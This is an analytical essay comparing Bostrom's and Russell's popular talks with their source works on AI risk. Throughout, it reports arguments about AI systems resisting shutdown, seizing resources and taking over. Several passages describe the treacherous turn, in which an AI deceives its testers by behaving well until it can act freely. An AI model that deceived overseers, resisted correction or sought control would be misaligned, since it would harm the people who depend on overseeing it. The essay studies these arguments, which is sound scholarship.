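# How AI risk researchers present their own arguments to mass audiences

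## What is self-popularization, and what is being compared?

In self-popularization, researchers present their own research or arguments to a general audience in a talk, broadcast, interview or popular book. Popular science has more often relied on journalists to explain what researchers write for their colleagues. TED, a non-profit conference organisation that began putting its talks online in 2006, helped researchers speak directly to the public, in talks of at most eighteen minutes.

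Several people who built the case that advanced AI could be dangerous have also presented it to mass audiences themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, made the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Less than a year later he gave a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), which has more than 4.6 million views. *Superintelligence* is the source work here, meaning the book, paper or report in which an author makes the argument in full.

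Stuart Russell's case has more stages. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a short mathematical paper he wrote with three colleagues, is about a robot that decides whether to let a person switch it off. It shows when such a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone. Russell described the result to a general audience in his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), and published a popular book, *Human Compatible* (2019), two and a half years later. In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio lectures. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, his research centre at Berkeley, he was the first computer scientist to do so.

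| Date | Work | Form | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Book | 14 h 17 min (audiobook) |
| 2015 | Bostrom, TED talk | Talk | 16 min 31 s |
| November 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* | Research paper | – |
| April 2017 | Russell, TED talk | Talk, with questions | 17 min 35 s |
| October 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | Popular book | 11 h 38 min (audiobook) |
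| December 2021 | Russell, Reith Lectures | Four radio broadcasts | 3 h 52 min |

Other researchers have done the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio spoke at TED that year. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, has made his case largely in interviews and lectures since he left Google in 2023. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has condensed his own long 2021 report on power-seeking AI.

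A retelling is a presentation of the argument by someone other than its author, and even a sympathetic one can introduce errors. In the TED talk, Bostrom cited a survey that asked experts for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would be 50 percent likely, and gave the median answer as 2040 or 2050. Haas (2015), introducing the talk on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wrote that Bostrom "posits we will hit ASI [artificial superintelligence] by 2040 or 2050". This sentence dropped the 50 percent probability and replaced human-level AI with something far more capable. Whether authors present their own arguments more accurately is an open question, since they know the qualifications best but also have the most reason to want to persuade.

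### The ideas in the argument

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition has to be broad because computers have long outperformed people at single tasks, as Wilks (2019) pointed out in a Gresham College lecture. Nobody considers a pocket calculator intelligent because it does arithmetic quickly.

Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers describe it by how long it lasts. A slow takeoff would take decades or more, which would leave time to pass new laws and try again if first attempts failed. A fast takeoff would take days or even minutes, and people would have little chance to correct a machine whose goals had turned out badly.

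The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible mind. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so a highly intelligent machine could in principle want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine whichever goal its designers choose.

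Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A machine whose goal lies in the future will usually have a better chance of reaching it if the machine is still running then and nobody has changed the goal, so it doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to stay on. Russell told his TED audience that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Bostrom's 2012 statement was more qualified. He wrote that such intermediate goals help in a wide range of situations and that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, but he also listed cases in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals, for instance to become a more trustworthy bargaining partner.

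The remaining idea is the problem of giving a machine the right objective. Both men explained it on stage with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. Russell calls this the "value alignment problem", in which people state an objective that differs from what they really want and a capable machine pursues the stated one. The other ideas make this mistake more serious. If the orthogonality thesis holds, designers cannot count on a machine's intelligence to correct a bad goal. If instrumental convergence also holds, the machine has a reason to resist people who try to correct the goal, and a fast takeoff would leave them little time to do so.

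### How much shorter is the talk?

The main text of *Superintelligence* is about fifty times as long as Bostrom's talk. The talk lasts 16 minutes and 31 seconds and has about 2,520 words in the transcript on Amara, a video-subtitling site, or some 153 words a minute. The book's main text has roughly 125,000 words. That figure is an estimate, but it is consistent with the unabridged audiobook, which lasts 857 minutes and would require a pace of 146 words a minute, ordinary for reading aloud. The ratio of book to talk is 49.6 by word count and 51.9 by running time.

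He condensed some chapters more than others. In the audiobook of *Superintelligence*, the chapter on the speed of takeoff lasts 52 minutes, while the passage in the talk where a machine overtakes the cleverest humans lasts 39 seconds, a ratio of 80 to 1. The chapter on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence lasts just under 35 minutes, and the talk covers both ideas, with examples, in about a minute, which is nearer 35 to 1. The announcement of a *Superintelligence reading group* on the forum LessWrong set about half a chapter for each weekly meeting. Half of the chapter on orthogonality and instrumental convergence, read aloud, takes about as long as the entire talk.

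Russell's formats vary more in length. *Human Compatible* lasts about 40 times as long as his TED talk, including the talk's questions. The four episodes in Podurama's listing of *The Reith Lectures podcast* run to about 58 minutes each, or a third of the book's length in total. Russell may have left a qualification out of the TED talk for lack of time. That explanation is much weaker for the radio lectures, although he gave one of the four to autonomous weapons and another to the future of work, which left less time for his central argument than the total suggests.

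### When the talk comes first

A talk can differ from a book because the speaker shortened the argument or because his views changed. For Bostrom, shortening probably explains the differences reasonably well. He published his two theses in 2012 and the book in July 2014, and gave the talk in 2015. His views could have shifted between the book and the talk, but he had little time to change them.

The order of dates makes the comparison harder for Russell. He was lecturing to the public on these questions before the 2016 off-switch paper existed. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported a public lecture he gave in Cambridge on containing AI and aligning its values with ours. His 2017 TED talk then came before his book, *Human Compatible*. If the book contains a caution that the talk lacks, Russell may have left it out of the talk, or he may not have arrived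 at it until later. The book alone cannot settle which, but the 2016 paper can for whatever it covers, because he had put his name to it before the talk.

Documents from the months around a talk also help show what the speaker believed at the time. In January 2017, three months before his TED talk, Russell (2017) showed fellow researchers a slide headed "Provably beneficial AI", his phrase for a machine proven, under stated conditions, to leave people better off. The slide listed this as a "desired theorem", to be followed by moving the theory "gradually towards reality". He was describing the general result as something still to be achieved, and the slide is better evidence of what he believed in April than anything he wrote in 2019.

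The meaning of a phrase can also change while its wording stays the same. Russell was still speaking about "provably beneficial AI" at Oxford in February 2025, and Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes this as AI whose actions people can bound and control using mathematical guarantees. Bounding what a machine does is a different aim from proving that it makes people better off. The difference may reflect Cheng's summary more than a change in Russell's thinking, but it is a reason not to read a later sense of the phrase into the earlier talk.

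### Five marks

Comparing a presentation with its source work means checking what the author did with each claim. Five marks cover the possibilities. For example, an engineer might write in a report, "If the upstream dam holds, the new clay levee will probably keep the town dry in a hundred-year flood," and then speak at the town hall.

| Mark | What the author did | Invented sentence at the town hall |
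|---|---|---|
| Kept | Made the same claim, perhaps in plainer words | "So long as the dam upstream holds, this bank of clay will probably keep you dry in a hundred-year flood." |
| Dropped | Left out a claim, or part of one | "The new clay levee will probably keep you dry in a hundred-year flood." |
| Hedged less | Made the claim with more confidence | "If the upstream dam holds, the new clay levee will keep you dry in a hundred-year flood." |
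| Reframed | Kept the claim but changed what it is about or what it supports | "If the upstream dam holds, the new clay levee will probably keep you dry in a hundred-year flood, so now is the time to buy a house here." |
| Added | Made a claim absent from the source work | "The levee will also bring down your insurance bills." |

One sentence can earn several marks, and a caution that appears only on stage counts as added.

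A hedge is a word or phrase that marks how sure the author is, such as "probably" or "in some scenarios". "Hedged less" is a meaningful difference only if hedges carry information and aren't just academic manners. Bostrom, at least, meant his to carry information. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he apologised for the clutter of "possibly" and "might" but told readers that he had placed each qualifier "carefully and deliberately". He also wrote there that many of the book's points were probably wrong, a general warning that a count of individual hedges would miss.

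Reframing is harder to spot because it can keep every word of the original claim. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), a short piece for general readers, Bostrom complained about one form of it, the tendency to assimilate complex new ideas to "a familiar cliché". Authors who use a film or a myth to explain their own idea risk doing this to it.

At fifty to one, an author drops nearly everything, so the number of dropped claims is a poor measure of how faithful a talk is. The kind of thing dropped matters much more. If the engineer had left out only the word "clay", the town would have learned less, but everything it heard would still follow from the report. Leaving out the dam is different because it removes a condition, which is an assumption that must hold for a claim or theorem to be true. The report supports "if the dam holds, the town will probably stay dry", but not the stronger claim "the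 town will probably stay dry", which nobody has shown to be true. Most of what a short talk omits, such as evidence, history and replies to objections, leaves the claim unchanged but gives the audience fewer grounds for believing it.

The source works include both qualifications that a speaker can safely drop and ones that an audience needs to hear. Bostrom mentioned some exceptions before stating the orthogonality thesis in 2012, including that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, and he wrote that these "should not obscure the main idea". A speaker discussing superintelligence can safely leave that exception out. The off-switch result depends on what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "two key assumptions": the person is at least somewhat rational, and the robot is uncertain what the person wants. An audience that never hears the first assumption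 could reasonably think the result covers people who make serious mistakes.

Whether a qualification is a detail or essential to the argument can depend on how the speaker uses the claim. Bostrom's footnote about possibility and practice is a detail if he argues only that a brilliant machine with a worthless goal could exist. But if a speaker uses the thesis to argue that such a machine is likely, the footnote marks a gap in the argument that a listener has no way to notice without hearing it.

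## Which steps of Bostrom's argument survive in his TED talk?

An argument that superintelligence is dangerous has to show that a machine with a worthless goal is likely, not just possible. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it is technically much easier to build a machine that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, and that without a special effort the first superintelligence may have some such simple goal. He left this reason out of the TED talk, where the danger comes mainly from people who choose a sensible goal and word it badly.

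Most of the book's other steps appear in the talk in some form. Bostrom dropped the possibility of many competing AIs, the treacherous turn (in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to), and all but one of the routes to superintelligence. He also never stated the book's conclusion. The words "extinction" and "catastrophe" do not occur in Amara's transcript of the talk.

### The argument in nine steps

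The 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, covers only the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom built the rest of the argument around them:

1. Several routes lead to superintelligence. Besides AI, they are emulating a human brain on a computer, enhancing people biologically, connecting brains to computers, and improving networks and organisations.
2. Takeoff may be fast. A machine near human level could help to improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.
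3. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. It could then form a "singleton", a single agent that settles what happens worldwide.
4. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
5. For a wide range of final goals, it would have reasons to preserve itself and its goals, become more intelligent, perfect its technology and acquire resources (instrumental convergence).
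6. A machine can fulfil a harmless-looking goal disastrously. It may satisfy the wording in a way that violates its designers' intentions, which Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation". Or it may use up the world's resources on the way to the intended result, which he calls "infrastructure profusion".
7. Good behaviour in tests does not show that a machine is safe, because a machine with bad goals also has reason to behave well while it is weak (the treacherous turn).
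8. People cannot rely on confining a superintelligence.
9. Its designers must therefore give it values that make it safe, which is a hard and unsolved problem (value loading).

In chapter 8, Bostrom combined the claims that the first superintelligence may shape the future (decisive strategic advantage), could easily have goals unlike any human's (orthogonality), and would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit (instrumental convergence). He concluded that humanity could quickly become extinct, because human bodies consist of useful atoms and people depend on many other resources to survive. He called this "a plausible default outcome" and added that the reasoning still had "some loose ends". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has a similar structure, in which the various routes to superintelligence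 and the machine's self-improvement support a separate claim, that superintelligence this century is a serious possibility.

Some steps of Bostrom's argument matter more than others. Only one route to superintelligence has to succeed, so the argument doesn't depend on any particular route. But if no AI ever gains a decisive advantage, strange goals are much less of a threat, since, as Bostrom wrote, "weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage".

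### The talk in order

| Starts at | What Bostrom told the audience | Place in the book's argument | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:25 | Small changes in the brain made modern technology possible | Background | Reframed |
| 2:54 | AI now learns from data | Routes | Kept for AI, dropped for the other four |
| 4:53 | Hardware outperforms nerve cells, and AI will rush past the human level | Takeoff | Kept, without the slower cases |
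| 7:04 | People's fate may depend on a superintelligence, as chimpanzees' fate depends on people | Why intelligence brings power | Kept |
| 7:34 | Machine intelligence is the last invention people will need to make | I. J. Good's sentence | Condition dropped |
| 8:12 | In some scenarios a superintelligence gets what it wants | Decisive strategic advantage | Claim kept, argument dropped |
| 9:16 | High intelligence need not bring worthwhile goals | Orthogonality | Kept in a weaker form |
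| 9:27 | An AI forces people to smile | Disastrous fulfilment | Kept |
| 9:52 | An AI turns the planet into a computer | Instrumental convergence | One case kept, general claim dropped |
| 11:46 | Confinement will eventually fail | Limits of confinement | Kept |
| 13:15 | An AI could learn what people value | Value loading | One approach kept |
| 15:04 | Researchers should solve the control problem in advance | Strategy | Mostly dropped |
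| – | – | Treacherous turn | Dropped |

Bostrom opened the talk with a graph of world GDP over the last 10,000 years, which stays flat and then shoots upwards. His book has a similar graph on its third page, but he used it there to discuss whether growth might speed up again, and wrote that he did not place much weight on the pattern. In the talk, he used the graph to ask what had made the modern world possible, and answered that it was minor changes in the brain. He illustrated these by comparing Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He argued that if such small changes led to everything people have achieved, another change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences. This version of the argument is better because it doesn't depend on extrapolating a curve.

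AI was the only such change he went on to discuss. In the book, emulating a human brain is a route to superintelligence. In the talk, "uploading of minds into computers" appears only in a list of things a superintelligence might develop. This omission barely weakens the main argument, since extra routes only make it more likely that somebody reaches superintelligence. But different routes could produce different kinds of mind. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom wrote that an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copies, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. He did not tell the audience that developers might be able to start from a human mind, or that he had considered in the book whether anyone should encourage them to.

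In the talk, Bostrom compared hardware to show how far machines could surpass people. A nerve cell fires perhaps 200 times a second and a transistor billions of times. Signals travel along nerves at no more than 100 metres a second but can cross a computer at the speed of light, and a computer can be as large as a warehouse. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a critical review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Davis (2014) objected that speed only saves time, since a slower machine can do everything a machine ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long. Bostrom's reply depends on material he left out of the talk. The book distinguishes "speed superintelligence", which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from "quality superintelligence", which is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. Bostrom also counted software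 advantages, such as the ease of copying and editing a digital mind, as Brundage (2015) noted in another review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

The talk's case that intelligence brings power rests almost entirely on a comparison with chimpanzees. Bostrom said that chimpanzees are physically stronger than people, yet their fate depends more on what people do than on what they do themselves. He had made the same comparison with gorillas in the preface to his book. Davis questioned the inference from brains to power. He argued that long before humans appeared, evolution had produced a much larger increase in brain size and complexity without any comparable gain in power, and he asked whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. The book's chapter on "cognitive superpowers" partly answers this objection by deriving power from particular skills, such as strategy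 and social manipulation, that an elephant lacks. The talk left out these skills, so its analogy is vulnerable to Davis's question.

### Good's last invention

Bostrom then told the audience, "Machine intelligence is the last invention that humanity will ever need to make." He didn't say that the idea came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom quoted Good's whole sentence in the book but left out the condition in the talk.

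In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a 2013 book on AI risk, Barrat writes that many other people have dropped it too. They usually also omit the first sentence of Good's paper, which states that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good hoped for more from the machine than the short quotation suggests, and he was also more worried about controlling it. His former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

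Without the proviso, Good's sentence implies that machines will do all further inventing for people, though a machine beyond human control might not. The talk gives that impression for the next half a minute, as Bostrom lists cures for ageing and the colonisation of space. He then turns to what goals the machine might have. Much of the remaining time concerns the problem of control, which Good raised in his last clause, so someone who heard the whole talk would not be misled for long.

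Restoring the clause would also have been awkward, because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, while Bostrom wanted people to have a solution before the machine exists. An earlier passage in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) fits the talk better. Good wrote there that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".

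### Can one machine get what it wants?

Bostrom spent 16 seconds on the decisive strategic advantage. He said that a superintelligence with mature technology would be extremely powerful and that "at least in some scenarios, it would be able to get what it wants". He kept the hedge but did not say which scenarios he meant or why anyone might doubt them.

In the book, much depends on how quickly a machine can improve. Bostrom expressed the rate at which its intelligence grows as a fraction:

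rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the skill behind it, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The developers supply most of the effort until what Bostrom calls the crossover point, after which the system supplies most of it. If the system's contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, and the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals.

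Brundage collected three objections to this account. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, with no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would vastly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology greatly speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, who gave his own TED talk on AI risk ten years later, suggested in 2015 that exponentially growing complexity might block further gains in intelligence.

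The crossover is Bostrom's best answer to Hanson, because a machine that does its own research doesn't have to wait for others to make advances. This answer works only if skill at AI research also helps improve all the machine's other skills. The crossover does not answer Grace or Bengio, who doubted that more effort or computing power would keep producing large gains. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had made a rapid takeover plausible enough to study but had not settled the matter. The TED audience could not have known that this step was disputed.

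Throughout the talk, Bostrom spoke of a single superintelligence, but his book *Superintelligence* also has a chapter on "multipolar scenarios", in which many AIs compete and none is in charge. The dangers in these scenarios include falling wages and a population that grows until most of its members live at subsistence level. A singleton, meaning a single dominant decision-maker, might still form later.

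Leaving this out also removed a condition on instrumental convergence. The strongest version, in which a machine acquires resources without limit, applies to an agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that when other agents of similar power may exist, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands and "may constitute important qualifications".

### What does the smile example show?

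Bostrom told the audience that there is "no necessary connection" between being highly intelligent and having an objective that people would find worthwhile. This claim is weaker than the orthogonality thesis, but it is enough for his argument, so he lost little by leaving the full thesis out.

He also kept an easily missed qualification. He had just defined intelligence as skill at steering the future towards a goal, and he limited his claim to intelligence "in this sense". The 2012 paper explains why the limit matters. Some philosophers hold that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom argued that even if they are right, a machine extremely good at choosing means to its ends might still lack whatever faculty this requires.

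Then he gave the example of an AI with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control of the world and sticks electrodes into people's facial muscles to produce constant grins.

The book contains the parts of this story in separate cases. In one, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces. In another, an AI with the goal of making people happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. The change in the AI's behaviour in the story resembles a third case, in which an AI pleases its project's sponsor with good answers and a delightful personality until it finds a more direct method. According to a commentary on the chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, such methods surprise people because they imagine an AI telling jokes, as human biases filter out the alternatives,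 while an AI may have no such filters.

The story assumes the orthogonality thesis and gives no independent reason to believe it. If every sufficiently intelligent machine came to want what its makers wanted, the machine in the story would not use the electrodes. Anyone who doubts the thesis can therefore reject the story. The most natural objection is that a superintelligence would surely know what its programmers meant. Bostrom raised this objection in his book and replied that the AI may well know what they meant, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, the LessWrong reading group's post on the chapter, condenses the objection and the reply to two lines, so Bostrom could probably have fitted them into the talk.

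The missing reply matters because Davis based a serious objection on the same point. He argued that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and that it is hard to see what would then stop its designers from making it follow that morality. He proposed choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bostrom's distinction between understanding and wanting explains why an AI that understood morality would not necessarily follow it, but it doesn't show that making the AI follow it is hard. Later in the talk, Bostrom recommended an AI that does what it predicts people would approve of, which is similar to Davis's proposal. They disagreed mainly about how difficult such an AI would be to build.

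The smile example is even weaker support for instrumental convergence. The AI takes over the world as a means to its goal, but an example with one goal cannot show that machines with quite different goals would do the same. The mathematical example comes closer to supporting it. An AI asked to solve a difficult problem turns the planet into a giant computer to increase its thinking capacity, and Bostrom said that this gives it "an instrumental reason" to do things to people that they might not approve of. He added that people threaten such a machine because they could prevent it from solving the problem.

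In the book's version, the AI's task is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and it converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware, including the bodies of anyone who had cared about the answer. The designers did want the answer, and the harm comes entirely from building the hardware to find it. The talk is much milder about what happens to the people. It also describes two machines that have different goals but both seize the planet. This comes close to the general claim that machines with many different goals would do the same, but Bostrom leaves the audience to generalise.

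In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to take over the world, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He concluded that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto machines. His premise is very close to the orthogonality thesis, so a listener who absorbed only that part of the talk might make the same mistake. The reply is instrumental convergence in its general form. A machine with no desire to dominate could still have a reason to take over if control over resources would help it reach almost any goal.

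Giving an AI a limited goal may not help either. In the book, an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips makes them and then keeps counting and inspecting them, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded and more computing power would always reduce its doubt. The talk leaves out this case, so a listener could reasonably suppose that the mathematical AI would stop once it had its answer.

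Bostrom told the audience that both examples teach the same lesson, that anyone who builds a powerful optimiser to pursue an objective had better make sure the objective "incorporates everything you care about". He then told the story of King Midas, which is usually read as a warning about greed, and explained that he meant it to illustrate "misconceived or poorly specified goals". The myth is a good example of perverse instantiation, but it doesn't fit the rest of his argument well. Midas's gift doesn't acquire resources or resist anyone, and in Ovid's version the god lets him wash it off, whereas people get no second attempt in the disasters Bostrom feared.

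The talk's examples therefore mostly support the narrower point that badly specified goals are dangerous. From these alone, a listener could conclude that better wording would solve the problem. In the book, Bostrom shows better wording failing too. An AI forbidden to interfere directly with facial muscles stimulates the part of the brain that controls them, and one told to make people happy instead stimulates their pleasure centres. Bostrom leaves these cases out of the talk, but three minutes after the examples he does give, he says that writing out everything people care about in computer code would be "a task beyond hopeless".

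Between the examples and the Midas story, Bostrom cautioned that things presumably won't go wrong in these particular ways, because "these are cartoon examples". In the book he had likewise written that his cases were "only meant as illustrations", but for the more worrying reason that a superintelligence might find methods that satisfy the goal even more fully than the ones he had thought of. Electrodes, for instance, are an inefficient way to maximise pleasure, and he thought the machine would more plausibly copy people's minds into computers and replay one minute of drugged ecstasy for ever. The talk's caution lets the audience discount the details, while in the book he warns that they could be stranger. The general claim is the same in both, and without a caution of this kind the talk would have come close to the "vivid Hollywood scenarios" he had rejected a minute earlier.

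### An AI that behaves well

The smile story includes the change in behaviour from a treacherous turn but not the deception. The AI pleases its user while it is weak, then does something terrible when it is strong because it has discovered a better method. In the book's sponsor example, an AI that discovers the method too early may hide it until nobody can resist. Bostrom had the core of this idea by 2012, when he warned that an agent might cooperate only because cooperation served its goal, and that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better by destroying humanity.

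The talk left out the consequence for testing. Suppose researchers watch an AI in a controlled environment and release it only if it behaves well. A friendly AI would pass, but so would an unfriendly one that understood it had to behave well to be released. The book makes this more troubling by describing decades of progress in which smarter cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots do less unintended damage. By the time somebody builds a system that could deceive its testers, the evidence suggests that more intelligence means more safety. Bostrom came closest to the point on stage when he said that an AI's values must match people's in new situations as well as in familiar ones "where we can easily check" its behaviour. He was warning that a test may not cover every case, but he didn't warn that the AI may be trying to pass it.

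In the talk, Bostrom's answer to those who would simply switch the machine off also leaves out the treacherous turn. He said people may have come to depend on the machine, and that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off but never managed it, because people can foresee threats and plan around them. Davis thought the problem easy to solve, since engineers could place a power cut-off inside a robot where the robot cannot reach it. The treacherous turn explains why such a cut-off might work perfectly and still not help. Somebody has to see a reason to use it while it can still make a difference, and an AI that behaves impeccably gives nobody a reason.

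Lack of time only partly explains why the talk omits the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a lightly edited extract from the book, covers it in about a thousand words, which would have filled about six and a half minutes of the talk. But the book's definition is 43 words long, or about 17 seconds at the speed Bostrom was speaking, and he spent longer than that on the smile example. He also argued in the talk, as he had at greater length in the book, that nobody should count on keeping a superintelligence contained forever.

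### Values and strategy

Bostrom proposed building an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to act on it, and he said he was fairly optimistic that this problem could be solved. The book also examines other approaches to value loading, including rewarding a system for good behaviour, giving it temporary goals until it can understand better ones, and evolving it by selection. In the talk, he also mentioned what he called "esoteric issues", such as the machine's decision theory, the rule by which it chooses among actions.

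In the talk, Bostrom left out the question of how to decide which values the machine should have, which takes up a whole chapter of the book. He spoke of "our values" and "what we value", as though people agreed. In the book, he considered whether the machine should follow what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer, do what is morally right, or do what its designers meant. A method for learning values does not choose among these, though a listener might think it does.

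Bostrom ends the talk with the moral of the fable that opens his book. In the fable, some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise a helpful owl, and they put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom dedicated the book to the sparrow who objects. He told the TED audience that building a superintelligence is hard, that making it safe is an additional challenge, and that somebody might solve the first problem without solving the second. He argued that researchers should therefore work out as much of the safety solution as they can in advance. He conceded that some parts may have to wait until researchers know how the machine will work. The few sparrows who stay behind to study taming have the same problem, because they have no owl to work with.

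In the book, this advice is part of a broader strategy. Brundage quotes its central principle, which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that increase the risk to humanity's survival, and to speed up those that reduce it. In the talk, Bostrom covered part of what should be sped up but said nothing about slowing down. He also omitted the book's discussion of how a race between projects could lead them to neglect safety, and the principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity. He therefore presented a problem that is partly about how companies and governments behave as one for technical researchers.

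Brundage found the strategy chapters abstract and short of concrete proposals, so the audience may not have missed much practical advice. But it didn't hear that the timing of AI development is open to argument. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* includes an argument from the book against delay. According to this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, so starting sooner would leave more time to prepare.

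## Does Bostrom sound surer on stage than in his book and survey?

Bostrom was no surer on stage than in *Superintelligence* about most of the claims he made in both, and he was more cautious about some. He sounded surer about how fast AI would pass the best human minds after reaching human level, and about whether a superintelligence would escape from confinement. He also sounded more hopeful that researchers can make such a machine safe.

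Counting qualifiers would not show whether Bostrom sounds surer on stage, because the ones he said he had placed deliberately in his book do not all express doubt. His preface lists eight, from "possibly" and "might" to "very likely" and "almost certainly". A speaker who replaced "almost certainly" with "probably" would sound less sure, but the count would stay the same.

Besides warning in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, Bostrom thought it likely that he had overlooked something important enough to invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He still considered the alternatives substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. The TED audience heard no such general warning, so it could judge his confidence only from the wording of each claim.

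### Seven claims in the book and the talk

The talk's wording in this table comes from Amara's transcript.

| Claim | In the book | In the talk | On stage he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough in AI comes this century | "somewhat likely" | "may"; "nobody really knows" when | Less sure |
| Humanity's fate then depends on the machine | "would depend" | "may depend" | Less sure |
| A superintelligence gets what it wants | Depends on how far its project is ahead | "at least in some scenarios" | About as sure |
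| Going from human level to genius is easier than reaching human level | "almost certainly" | "probably" | Less sure |
| How long the step from human level takes | More likely minutes to years than decades | "a few moments" | Surer |
| Confinement fails | Nobody should count on it to hold | "Sooner or later, it will out" | Surer |
| People can solve the control problem | "looks quite difficult" | "quite difficult", but "fairly optimistic" | More hopeful |

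Bostrom is blunter about the stakes in his preface than on stage. He wrote that people will apparently get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. In the talk, he said only that switching the machine off is "not necessarily so easy" and that people should not be confident they have it under control.

Bostrom was mostly careful about dates too. In the preface, he writes that the book's argument does not assume that a big breakthrough is near. In the talk, he introduced superintelligence by saying that some of his colleagues think "we're on the verge" of a profound change. He later said that human-level AI could come "much, much later, or sooner", but he never told the audience that his argument did not depend on those colleagues being right.

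### Who were the "leading A.I. experts"?

The talk's forecast of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050 came from a survey Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Bostrom told the audience they had asked "some of the world's leading A.I. experts". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the full results. A preprint copy is dated August 2025, but the answers are from 2012 and 2013.

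| Group | Asked in | Responses | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI: participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
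| TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | – | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians. "Leading experts" describes the TOP100 group well, but that group supplied only 29 of the 170 responses, or 17 percent. The two conference groups, PT-AI and AGI, supplied 68 percent, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. According to Müller and Bostrom, most PT-AI participants did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Most AGI participants did technical work, but had attended because they wanted the field to return to building general AI.

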